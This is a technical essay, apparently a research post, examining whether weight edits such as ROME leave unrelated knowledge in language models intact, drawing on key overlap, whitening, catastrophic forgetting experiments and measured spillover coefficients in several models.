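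Which estimate is right depends on whether the contributions push in the same direction. If someone edits the model to say that one crop after another grows underground, every edit pushes towards the same word, and if the crops' keys are similar, their overlaps with the tax key will tend to have the same sign. With an overlap of $+1/64$ each time, inheritance tax gets the equivalent of a full edit after only 64 edits, not 4,096. For a random mixture of facts, the square root is the better guess. Guo's proof supports it, because the variance of the disturbance grows in proportion to the number of edits, and the typical size is the square root of the variance. With Guo's values, the limit would then be about 85 edits.

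But Guo's measurements fit linear growth better. The number of edits that a model could take before it lost too many other facts rose 2.6-fold, from about 5 in GPT-2 Small to about 13 in Llama 2 7B. The vectors in the larger model are 5.3 times as long, so that number would have grown 5.3-fold with random signs and 2.3-fold with linear growth. The two models are quite different, so this is weak evidence that the overlaps between real keys don't have random signs.

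Later edits also weaken earlier ones. Hu and colleagues point out that all the later edits in a series interfere with the first, while none interfere with the last. If the first edit changes the model's answer to say that avocados grow underground, the next 999 edits may partly undo that change.

### What all keys have in common

Anderson assumed that the activities in a pattern average to zero, which he justified by measuring each neuron's activity from its resting level. The keys in a language model have no such baseline. Meng and colleagues read them after the MLP layer's non-linearity, and if that is the ReLU, no entry of a key is ever negative. The dot product of two keys is then never negative, and every unit that both topics activate increases it.

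A small calculation shows how much this matters. Take two keys that have nothing to do with each other, whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and apply the ReLU to both. Before the ReLU, their cosine is close to zero. Afterwards, an entry has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and mean square $1/2$, so the cosine is close to

$$\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32$$

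The tax key would now get 32% of the avocado edit, rather than the 1.6% estimated earlier. Adding dimensions wouldn't reduce this overlap, because it comes from a component that all keys share. After ten edits, the spillover would be as large as a full edit, even if each edit pushed the output in its own random direction.

Keys with more zeros overlap less, as Kohonen noted. If each unit is either on or off, and a random fraction $a$ of the units is on for each topic, the cosine between two unrelated keys is about $a$. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, between 10% and 50% of the units were active on a typical input, which would mean cosines between 0.1 and 0.5. These figures are only rough, because GPT-2's activation function is smoother than the ReLU and returns slightly negative numbers for some inputs. Still, we should not expect raw cosines near zero, so the simple version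 of the argument fails here.

### Writing where other keys seldom point

*Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators* (Kohonen and Ruohonen, 1973) showed that a matrix can have perfect recall if its keys are linearly independent, even if they aren't orthogonal. Keys are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others. When there are too many keys for that, one can still choose the matrix with the smallest total squared error.

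In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied how to change one entry in such a memory, using image generators. One of their edits made a model draw treetops in place of the tops of church towers. Meng and colleagues adopted the method for ROME.

We want to add a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ that gives avocados the new value, so that $\Delta k = v_* - Wk$. Among all such matrices, we look for the one that disturbs other keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ least, as measured by the average of $\|\Delta k_i\|^2$. This average depends on the keys only through their second-moment matrix $C$, the average of $k_i k_i^{\top}$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a vector of multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint, gives

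$$\Delta\, C = \Lambda\,k^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$$

and the constraint then fixes the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

This is the ROME update, $W + \Lambda(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$. It is still a rank-one edit, but its input vector is $C^{-1}k$ instead of $k$. (Bau and colleagues and Meng and colleagues derive it by assuming that $W$ already stores its old pairs with the least possible squared error. That is a doubtful assumption about a matrix trained to predict text, but minimising the disturbance directly leads to the same formula without it.)

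The output for another key now moves by $v_* - Wk$ times the *spillover coefficient*

$$s(k,k') = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

which takes the place of the cosine. Hu and colleagues describe it as a normalised dot product after whitening. *Whitening* multiplies every vector by $C^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of the second-moment matrix. This shrinks the directions in which keys are usually large and stretches those in which they are usually small, until the keys are equally large on average in all directions.

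Two dimensions are enough to see what this does. Suppose that all keys are about 3 along the first axis, which is their common component, and that topics differ only along the second:

- avocado: $(3, 1)$
- inheritance tax: $(3, -1)$
- guacamole: $(3, 0.2)$

The plain rule gives inheritance tax $(9-1)/(9+1) = 80\%$ of the avocado edit. Suppose that over a large sample of text, the squared coordinates average 9 on the first axis and 1 on the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Whitening then divides the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Avocado becomes $(1, 1)$ and inheritance tax becomes $(1, -1)$. These are orthogonal, so the corrected edit has no effect on inheritance tax. Guacamole becomes $(1, 0.2)$ and gets 60% of the edit, compared with 92% under the plain rule.

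Whitening also rescues the estimate of $1/\sqrt d$. If we average the squared coefficient over all the keys that went into $C$, the matrices cancel:

$$\text{average of } s^2 = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}\,C\,C^{-1}k}{(k^{\top}C^{-1}k)^2} = \frac{1}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

The average value of $k^{\top}C^{-1}k$ is $d$. For an edit to a key with that average value, the typical coefficient is therefore $1/\sqrt d$, which with 4,096 dimensions is again 1.6%. This time we didn't have to assume that anything was random, and the result holds however large a component the keys share. But it is an average over text, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular topic. Hu and colleagues measured how widely the coefficients of real models are spread around it.

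### What the correction costs

The corrected edit acts mostly along directions that other keys seldom use, so a topic whose keys do use them gets more of the edit than it would under the plain rule. In the two-dimensional example, a key at $(0, 3)$ gets 30% of the avocado edit under the plain rule and 150% under the corrected one. Such keys must be rare, because the average square along the second axis is small. Whitening therefore protects common kinds of text partly by letting the edit affect unusual kinds more.

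Which keys count as common depends on the text used to estimate $C$. Meng and colleagues used 100,000 keys from Wikipedia articles, taking every token and not only the names of things. A model edited this way has less protection on text unlike Wikipedia, such as computer code or a chat between teenagers.

No choice of $\Delta$ can remove spillover altogether if the model has enough topics. Suppose the other keys together span the whole space. The avocado key is then a weighted sum of them, and an edit that changed nothing for any of them would change nothing for avocados. Guo makes a version of this argument for models that store more features than they have dimensions. Real edits have to settle for small disturbances, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, express many current methods as a trade-off between two sums:

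$$\sum_i \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_j \|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

The first sum is over the facts to change, with $m_i$ as their new values, and the second is over a sample of everything else. For a single fact, the best $\Delta$ points in exactly the ROME direction but makes slightly less than the full change. A larger $\lambda$ makes the change smaller.

Bau and colleagues noticed that the direction $C^{-1}k$ depends only on the keys, and the new value enters only through $\Lambda$. Whether we edit the matrix to place avocados underground or at the bottom of the sea, the edit affects the same other topics in the same proportions. In principle, we could list the topics at risk before choosing the new value.

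A plain gradient step lacks this correction, so it changes the matrix along $k$ itself, including the common component. Training only on avocado text should therefore disturb other topics more than a ROME edit of the same size, unless something else in the network or the training compensates.

### What absorbs the small remainder

Even a coefficient of 1.6% changes the matrix's output for inheritance tax. The model may still write the same answer, because later parts of the network can filter out small changes.

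Units in later MLP layers block some of the spillover. If the input to a ReLU unit was −0.5 and the spillover raises it by 0.02, the unit still returns zero, so the change stops there. Kohonen also used a threshold in a computer simulation. He stored two patterns on a grid of 140 elements using 4,000 randomly placed connections, then recalled them from fragments. He set every recalled signal above 5.5 to one and all others to zero, which recovered most of each pattern without the noise.

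This protection is incomplete. A unit that was already active passes on the whole 0.02, and a unit whose input was −0.01 switches on. With GPT-2's smoother function, even the unit at −0.5 lets through about 13% of a small change. The residual stream also carries the spillover directly to the last layer, bypassing the units that might have stopped it. The filtering works only on small changes, so it helps little once a thousand edits have added up.

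The second filter is the choice of the next word. Kohonen suggested sorting patterns into classes by picking the class with the largest signal, and a language model that always picks the most likely token does much the same. Small changes in the scores don't change the text as long as the same token scores highest.

In the earlier example, the model gave "on" a probability of 0.6 and "underground" 0.001 after "Avocados grow". The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities, so this ratio of 600 to 1 corresponds to a score difference of 6.4. Suppose the edit raises the score of "underground" by 8 relative to "on", making it about five times as likely as "on". In a sentence about inheritance tax, the effect is 1/64 as large if the later layers pass the change on in proportion. The score of "underground" then rises by $8/64 = 0.125$, which increases its probability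 by about 13%, say from 1 in a million to 1.13 in a million. The right answer there may lead its nearest rival by 3, making it 20 times as likely, and it stays ahead after the edit.

The same margin can also keep an answer from changing when it should. Guacamole gets 60% of the edit, so the score for "underground" rises by 4.8. If "on" was also 600 times as likely as "underground" for guacamole, it is still about five times as likely after the edit. The model would then output that avocados grow underground but that guacamole comes from a fruit that grows on trees.

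Enough edits can erase the correct word's lead. If every edit raised the same wrong word's score by 0.125, a lead of 3 would be gone after 24 edits. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower that score by 0.125, it would typically take about 576. In practice, edits raise different words, most of which are unlikely in a sentence about tax, so changing an answer there should take even more edits. Answers about neighbouring topics are more at risk, because the edit raises a word that was already plausible and the keys overlap more.

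Meng and colleagues tested whether an edit changes a model's answers about neighbouring subjects. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower, for example, they would check whether the model still puts the Louvre in Paris. In GPT-J, a ROME edit cut the true answer's average lead in probability over the newly written one by more than a quarter, from 7.3 to 5.2 percentage points. But the share of prompts on which the true answer was ahead fell only from 83.0% to 78.9%.

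Liu and colleagues write that tests of which answer the model gives a higher probability "only detect large, targeted shifts". They propose comparing the model's whole next-token distribution before and after the edit, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

Margins also protect less when a program picks each token at random according to its probability, as most chat programs do. If spillover raises a word's probability from 2% to 4%, the word appears twice as often, even though it was never the most likely choice. Long answers can change even without random picks, because they contain many near ties, such as between "but" and "however". If spillover changes which word is chosen in one of them, the model writes the rest of the answer based on different preceding text.

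## Does spreading knowledge over many weights protect it or endanger it?

In the formulas for a single matrix, spillover depends on how much two keys overlap, and the number of weights changed doesn't appear. But people who explain locality by distributed representations often mean that knowledge is spread over so many weights that a tiny change to each can't hurt anything else. Hinton and colleagues come close to this when they write that a network can store a new item without wiping out old ones "by modifying a very large number of weights very slightly". Within a few years, other researchers were attributing sudden and almost total forgetting to the same shared weights.

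### What a damaged network still knows

Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to turn the spellings of 20 three-letter words into their meanings, each a random selection from 30 units. The only route from spelling to meaning ran through 20 units in the middle. Each middle unit helped with many words, and each word used many middle units. After long training, the network was right 99.9% of the time.

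Removing one middle unit typically made several words slightly less reliable, with 140 errors in 10,000 tests. If each word had its own middle unit, removing one would have deleted one word completely. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced exactly the meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compare these errors to those of people with a certain kind of brain damage, who may read "peach" aloud as "apricot".

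They also added random noise to all the connections of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network, which recovered quickly. When they left a few words out of the retraining, the network got much better at those words too, although the retrained words contained no clue to the meanings of the omitted ones. Their explanation is that every weight helps to encode the retrained words, so retraining removes noise from every weight.

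That recovery is an example of spillover, since training on some words changed the answers for others. The spillover helped because the same noise had damaged the answers for all the words. Generalisation from chimpanzees to gorillas also depends on shared weights, so neither benefit is evidence that new learning will leave old knowledge unchanged.

Knowledge spread over many weights also survives random damage much more easily than it survives new learning. Suppose the topic of avocados activates 100 units, and the weight from each unit to an output changes by 0.01. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the output moves by about $0.01\times\sqrt{100}=0.1$. If learning sets the signs to raise the output, the changes add up to 1. For another topic that activates 100 units, half of them shared with avocados, the output then moves by 0.5, which is five times the typical effect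 of random changes to all its weights. The conspiracy effect applies to any pattern that overlaps with the intended one.

### Learning the twos and losing the ones

McCloskey and Cohen published the best-known warning in 1989. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, they first taught a network the 17 sums that add one to a digit from 1 to 9, in either order, until it knew them thoroughly. They then trained it only on the 17 sums with a two. Within five rounds, its score on the first set had dropped from 100% to 20%. After 10 rounds it was 1%, and after 15 the network got none of them right. They called this *catastrophic interference*, also known as catastrophic forgetting.

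They found the same thing with a memory task psychologists had used on people. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) describes the task. People learn a list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, and then a second list that gives the same first words new partners, such as locomotive–banana. After learning the second list, people can still recall more than half of the first. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. *Connectionist Models of Recognition Memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) also reports that networks rapidly forgot well-learned items when they learned new ones. With more learning, they could even become worse at telling studied items from new ones.

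Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the addition network with 28 input units, 24 output units and 50 hidden units between them. Each set had 16 sums. The number of ones the network answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one training pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five.

The network had kept some of what it knew about the ones, though. When Hetherington and Seidenberg added them back to its training, its score on them rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes, and it relearned them faster than it learned the threes, which were new to it. They also tried phasing in new sums while phasing out old sums. The network then still got 91% of the ones right 35 passes after it had last trained on them.

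The way these networks represent digits limits what we can learn from the experiment about unrelated topics such as avocados and tax law. Each digit switches on three neighbouring units out of twelve, and the next digit switches on the three units one position along, so 1 and 2 share two of their three units. Counting the plus sign, 1+5 and 2+5 share six of their seven active input units. The cosine similarity between the two inputs is 0.86, yet they need different answers. In the word lists, the first words are identical and only a marker for the list differs. So these experiments are more like teaching a model about avocados and testing it on mangoes than testing it on inheritance tax.

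### Overlap as the cause

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that overlap between patterns in the hidden layer directly causes catastrophic forgetting. A lack of storage capacity isn't the cause, because a single new item can destroy everything a network learned earlier even when the network is far from full.

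French measured the overlap between two patterns by taking the smaller activity at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For example, the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3. For activities between 0 and 1, this measure and the dot product are both zero exactly when no unit is active in both patterns.

To reduce the overlap, French "sharpened" each hidden pattern during training. The $k$ most active units become slightly more active and the rest slightly less:

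$$a \rightarrow a + \alpha(1-a)\ \text{ for the top } k, \qquad a \rightarrow a - \alpha a\ \text{ for the others}$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. The training program then adjusts the weights leading into the hidden layer to move the activities towards these new values.

French tried this on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations and then one more, and French counted the training cycles it needed to relearn one of the first eleven. Without sharpening, it needed 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit reduced this to 81, and sharpening two reduced it to 53. With three units sharpened it rose to 175, and with four it rose to 326.

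French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that still allows each item to have its own combination. With eight units and twelve items, sharpening one unit per item allows only 8 combinations, which is too few, while sharpening two allows 28. The rule therefore gives two, which also worked best in the experiment.

Sharpening reduces overlap by concentrating each pattern in a few units, but a later technique of French's suggests that the spread itself does not cause forgetting. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a summary from 1993, describes how the technique pushed successive hidden patterns apart when their desired outputs differed. The patterns ended up "both distributed and well separated", and the network forgot significantly less.

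### One change under three codes

We can separate the effects of spread and overlap by making the same change in three imaginary layers whose units are either on or off. In each layer, we raise one output for avocados by 1, dividing the increase equally among the active units' weights to that output. One layer gives every topic its own unit. In the other two, unrelated topics have random patterns of active units. We assume that guacamole shares many active units with avocado wherever the layer lets topics share units.

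| | One unit per topic | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Units active for avocado | 1 | 500 | 100 |
| Change to each of their weights | 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Units shared with guacamole | 0 | 400 | 60 |
| Units shared with tax law, on average | 0 | 250 | 1 |
| Change in guacamole's output | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Change in tax law's output | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
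| Avocado's output lost with one of its units | all | 0.2% | 1% |

The dense code changes the most weights by the smallest amounts, and it has by far the worst spillover on tax law. The code with one unit per topic changes a single weight by a lot and has no spillover. So spreading knowledge over many weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for locality. Low overlap between topics protects tax law. Giving each topic its own unit achieves this, but 1,000 units can then hold only 1,000 topics, nothing learned about avocados carries over to guacamole, and losing one unit erases a topic.

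Widening a layer of on/off units doesn't help by itself. In a layer of a million units, if half were on for each topic, tax law would still get half of the change made for avocados. This may be why Hetherington and Seidenberg got essentially the same results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units. Width helps because it allows sparser patterns. If 1% of units are active, a layer of 50 has less than one active unit, but a layer of 10,000 has 100, enough for topics to share some and not others. Width also helps a dense code directly if its units' activities average to zero, as Anderson assumed.

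Spreading knowledge over many weights helps locality by making spillover more even. Suppose that each topic used one unit picked at random from 100. The average spillover would be 1%, as in the sparse code, but one unrelated topic in a hundred would get the full avocado change and the others none. In the sparse code, nearly every unrelated topic gets between 0 and 4% of the change. Later thresholds and the margins between answers can absorb changes of that size but can do little about a full one.

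French also describes a more extreme sparse code, a memory that Kanerva proposed in 1988. It has a million locations with 1,000 counters each. Storing one 1,000-bit string changes every counter at about 1,000 locations, or around a million counters in total. But two unrelated strings share only about one location on average. New strings don't noticeably disturb old ones until the memory holds somewhat fewer than 100,000 strings, by which point each location has been used for nearly a hundred of them.

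Hinton and colleagues calculated in 1986 that sharing is safe only under certain conditions. They estimated how often a network like their spelling network would add a wrong element to a word's meaning because all the word's middle units happened to support it. Suppose each word uses 10 middle units and each unit serves 40 words. Their formula gives a wrong element about 13 chances in a million of being added if it occurs in 1% of meanings, but an 85% chance if it occurs in 10% of them.

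### Mixing old material with new

French expected that sharpening a network's patterns to reduce their overlap would make the network generalise less well, and French's review reports that later work on sparse codes found this. McClelland and colleagues therefore looked for a way to avoid forgetting while keeping the overlap.

Researchers trained a network on facts about plants and animals, such as that canaries can fly. They then taught it one new fact, that a sparrow is a bird, while continuing to train it on the old ones. The network gave sparrows an internal pattern that overlapped with those for robins and canaries, which let it answer correctly about what sparrows have and can do.

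McClelland and colleagues then taught the network that penguins are birds that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned quickly, but it came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent all plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, a method they called interleaved learning, it learned more slowly but with very little interference. They propose that this is why the brain has two memory systems, a hippocampus that stores new memories quickly and a neocortex that learns them gradually as they come up again among other material.

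The dense code shows why mixing works. Teaching the avocado fact raises the output for avocados by 1 and the output for tax law by 0.5. If the next example is about tax law, training on it removes the 0.5, which also lowers the output for avocados by 0.25. The output for avocados is 0.75 after this first round, 0.94 after a second and 0.98 after a third, and the output for tax law returns to 0 each time. The two patterns still overlap by half, but training gradually moves the change onto the units that only one of them uses.

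So training can preserve overlapping knowledge as long as it still includes examples of that knowledge. ROME's whitened edit relies on much the same idea, using its second-moment matrix in place of the old examples.

### From fifty hidden units to a language model

Language models differ from the networks of 1989 in several ways that should reduce forgetting. One is that their layers have thousands of units, but this helps only if the patterns are also sparse or balanced around zero. The evidence on sparsity is mixed. Geva and colleagues measured unit activity close to the dense code, while Bushnaq and colleagues' model needed only a small share of its weight pieces at any one token, which is closer to the sparse one.

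Pre-training is probably the more important difference. The addition network started from random weights and had learned only the ones before training on the twos. French's review describes experiments by McRae and Hetherington in which a network was first trained on random samples from a highly structured domain. After that, learning new items no longer caused catastrophic interference. The new items resembled those the network had already learned, so they required little change, and its hidden patterns had become more nearly orthogonal without any special procedure. A language model has trained on a very large amount of text before anyone teaches it that avocados grow underground. It already has patterns for avocados, soil and growing, and has to change only how they are connected.

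The order of training also matters. Pre-training mixes text about avocados, tax law and Norse myth, much like interleaved learning. But training the model afterwards on avocado text alone repeats McCloskey and Cohen's procedure, and nothing in the new text corrects the spillover on tax law.

Making networks bigger and deeper has not by itself stopped forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, still reports that deep networks tend to forget when they train on something new. The idea that width, sparsity and pre-training protect a language model's other knowledge is therefore partly an extrapolation from networks with a few dozen units. Whether it holds depends on how much the patterns for unrelated topics overlap in large models.

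## How far apart are unrelated concepts in real language models?

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap in eleven models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama 2, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 128 random facts that all the models complete correctly, for example that Vladimir Mayakovsky was a native speaker of Russian. At each layer, they recorded the key at the last token of each subject. For all 128 × 128 pairs of subjects, they then computed the spillover coefficient of a whitened edit, which is the share of a change to the first subject that the second also gets.

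Apart from each fact's coefficient with itself, which is always 1, the coefficients form a sharp peak at zero with long tails. The peak is narrower in larger models. In the first layer, the twentieth-highest of the 16,256 coefficients is 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J.

So premise 3 holds for nearly all of these pairs, at least after whitening. This is a fairly demanding test because the subjects are mostly people, places and products, which have more in common than avocados and tax law do.

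### Right angles, but only after whitening

Hu and colleagues also measured the angles between keys in the last layer of the two Llama 3 models. After whitening, most angles were close to 90°. The angles between raw keys did not tend to be close to 90°, and the earlier argument about the ReLU doesn't explain why, because Llama 3's keys can have entries of either sign.

Vectors in the residual stream point in even more similar directions. According to *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), which covers five model families, the average cosine between random pairs exceeds 0.85 at mid-depth in every model. In some layers of OPT and Qwen3, it reaches 0.99.

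Suppose each vector is the sum of one common vector and a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another and to the common vector. A cosine of 0.85 then means that the common vector accounts for 85% of the squared length. If a matrix read these vectors directly, a plain gradient step would give inheritance tax 85% of the change meant for avocados. (MLP layers rescale the vectors first, which may remove some of the common part.)

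For their editing method *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) looked for parts that the keys themselves share. They computed the keys of 10,000 named things and found the directions that account for most of the keys' combined squared length. They interpret these directions as general properties, such as being a proper noun. *SUIT* subtracts them from a key before editing, because an edit along them could affect unrelated names.

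Hu and colleagues read the angles near 90° as a sign that models tend to store different facts in orthogonal directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives a reason to doubt this. Its experiments used directions for concepts, computed from the whitened output matrix of Gemma 2B. The directions for joy and sadness were nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Directions for nonsense categories made of random objects were nearly orthogonal too, as were directions computed from a matrix of random numbers. In 2,048 dimensions, we should expect directions to be nearly orthogonal by default after whitening.

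The critique concerns output vectors, but something similar applies to keys. Whitening by itself fixes the average squared coefficient over the text used to estimate $C$, as derived earlier. This hardly matters for locality, since an edit spills over just as little when the right angles come from whitening alone. But it makes an angle near 90° weak evidence that two topics are unrelated. If joy and sadness can be nearly orthogonal, so can avocado and guacamole, and then an edit to avocados won't change the facts about guacamole that it should.

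Random directions are also about as good as a model can get. Among $\nu$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $\nu$ larger than $m$, at least one pair must have an overlap, positive or negative, of size

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}}$$

or more. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, which gives 0.036. The typical overlap of random directions, $1/\sqrt{768}$, is also 0.036.

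Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use this bound to explain why larger models predict text better. They measured the overlaps between the rows of the output matrix in four model families, with models ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, so doubling the width roughly halved it. This result doesn't depend on whitening, and it supports the finding that larger models keep unrelated concepts further apart.

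In the toy model, frequent features came close to the best possible arrangement, while rare ones overlapped more. If language models are similar, a rare word such as "cherimoya" would overlap more with unrelated concepts than a more common one such as "avocado".

### Pairs that score close to 1

An average near zero doesn't rule out high coefficients for particular pairs of subjects. The table lists some of the highest that Hu and colleagues found in the first layer. The subject before each arrow is the one someone would edit.

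| | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky → Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Pierre Trabaud → Patrick Rambaud | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1 → Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Twentieth-highest of all pairs | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

Hu and colleagues predict that if someone edited this layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language, the model would also give French as Bukovsky's.

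In GPT-J's list, fourteen coefficients are 1.00 and the next is 0.13. The fourteen come from seven pairs of subjects, each counted in both directions. The two subjects in each pair end the same way: "-ovsky", "-aud", "-ov", ".1", "Afghanistan", "Croatia" and "University of Washington". The University of Washington pair is the same subject in two facts. Hu and colleagues take the gap between 1.00 and 0.13 as a sign that larger models can make finer distinctions.

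GPT-J's design offers a simpler explanation. Its first MLP layer receives the current token's input vector before any attention layer has added to it, and that vector doesn't depend on the token's position. Two subjects with the same last token therefore have exactly the same key in this layer, so any edit there affects both in full. In GPT-2, attention comes first and the input includes the position, so the keys differ slightly.

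If a tokenizer splits "avocado" so that its last token is "ado", an edit to GPT-J's first layer to encode that avocados grow underground would apply equally to any other word ending in that token, perhaps "desperado", because the key at that layer represents the token and not yet the concept. Editing a later layer should work better, because attention has by then brought in information from the word's earlier tokens. Hu and colleagues report that the other layers also have overlapping pairs, though not necessarily the same ones.

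These extreme pairs also complicate one of their main measures. Hu and colleagues summarise each layer by the kurtosis of its coefficients $s$, whose mean is $\bar s$:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of }(s-\bar s)^4}{\left(\text{average of }(s-\bar s)^2\right)^2}$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with a sharper peak and longer tails has a higher one. The researchers treat high kurtosis as a sign of little overlap. Kurtosis tends to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. It is lower in later layers, so they conclude that those layers have more overlap.

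But kurtosis uses fourth powers, so a few large values can dominate it. Suppose 14 of GPT-J's 16,256 coefficients are 1 and the rest follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1/128, which is $1/\sqrt d$ for its 16,384-dimensional keys. The kurtosis is then about 1,000. Removing the 14 lowers it to 3, although the typical overlap is the same. The lower kurtosis in later layers could therefore mean that pairs like Mayakovsky and Bukovsky overlap less there, which would be good for locality. The falling values in the table's last row are better evidence that overlap shrinks in larger models, though they cover only the first layer of four models.

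### Prompts that share words

Shared wording still affects how close two prompts' vectors are in deeper layers. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, give the example of "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The vector for this prompt is often closer to that of "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to that of a paraphrase, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of".

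Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. Each test uses a prompt, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares many of the prompt's words but means something else. For example, these might be "Avocados grow on", "The place to look for a growing avocado is on" and "Apricots grow on". A layer succeeds if its vectors for the prompt and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its vector for the distractor.

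Failures occurred throughout the models, but they were most common around the middle, roughly 40% to 60% of the way up, and less common in the last layers. A simple classifier also had the most trouble identifying a token from its vector in those middle layers. So shared words can keep two prompts close together even in layers where the words are hard to recover.

Training the models to follow instructions made little difference in the lower half. Rizwan and colleagues also tested models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. These were almost perfect when the distractor contained a different name, but still did poorly when it differed only in an attribute, such as a colour, or in who did what to whom.

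The distractors are seldom completely unrelated to the prompt. Portsmouth and Pittsburgh are both cities, so some of the closeness may come from a shared topic rather than shared wording. The vectors are also raw, and each represents a whole prompt, either as the average over its tokens or as the vector at its last token. ROME instead uses the whitened key at the end of the subject's name, where "Avocados" and "Apricots" differ.

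Shared wording should therefore be a bigger problem for ordinary training, which changes a matrix along the keys of all the tokens, including "grow" and "on". But it can also cause problems for edits. When Rizwan and colleagues edited a model's weights, its outputs changed more for prompts that shared wording with the edited prompt than for prompts that didn't.

### Unrelated to whom?

Hu and colleagues suggest that the pairs with high coefficients in every model may be closely related after all. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky were both native speakers of Russian, and Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 are both operating systems. But in GPT-2 Large, the Honda CBX, a motorcycle, has a coefficient of 0.37 with the video game Final Fantasy X, and the Honda S2000, a sports car, has one of 0.41 with Windows 2000. It's hard to see what the first pair has in common besides the letter X, or the second besides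 the number 2000.

Even the two Vladimirs are unrelated for the purposes of an edit. Mayakovsky was a poet who died in 1930, and Bukovsky was a dissident born in 1942, so changing the native language of one is no reason to change the other's. Calling them related "to the model" would make premise 3 circular.

So the simplest form of the premise, that any two things a person would call unrelated have nearly orthogonal patterns, is false. But I think two topics do have nearly orthogonal patterns if they are unrelated in meaning and the text about them doesn't share wording where the edit is applied. Anyone with the tokenizer can check for shared wording in advance without looking at the weights, so this narrower premise can still be used to make predictions.

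A model may also relate concepts that are similar in neither meaning nor wording. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes toy networks trained on features that tend to occur together, including some taken from internet text. The networks gave these features overlapping directions, so that when one was active, its interference helped recover the others. This was especially common when the networks had few dimensions.

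If language models do this too, a concept's neighbours depend partly on what people happen to write about it. For example, years of articles blaming avocado toast for young people not owning homes may have moved avocados closer to house prices. Someone editing a fact about avocados could also check for this in advance by counting how often the two topics appear together, but few would think to do so.

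### Connections between unrelated features

Overlap also creates connections that don't help the model. Suppose a feature for avocados adds the direction $w$ to the residual stream, and a feature for tax law is active when the stream points along $r$. The connection then has strength $r\cdot w$, even if training never gave the model a reason to connect the two features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections *interference weights*. They arise because the features have to share too few dimensions, and they don't improve the model's predictions and can make them worse.

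Olah and colleagues took the small network from the earlier work on superposition, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and trained it twice from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Two language models trained on the same text might therefore have different interference weights, so an edit about avocados that is safe in one could affect an unrelated topic in the other.

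They also tried two sets of 100 features in which features from different sets were never active together. Avocados and tax law are more like features from different sets. The connections between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were strongly negative. This result agrees with the earlier calculation that two features can share a dimension with the least harm when they never occur together.

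In a somewhat more realistic toy network, useful connections and interference weights overlapped in size, so looking for small connections would not reliably find the interference weights. Olah and colleagues present all this as an informal note and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.
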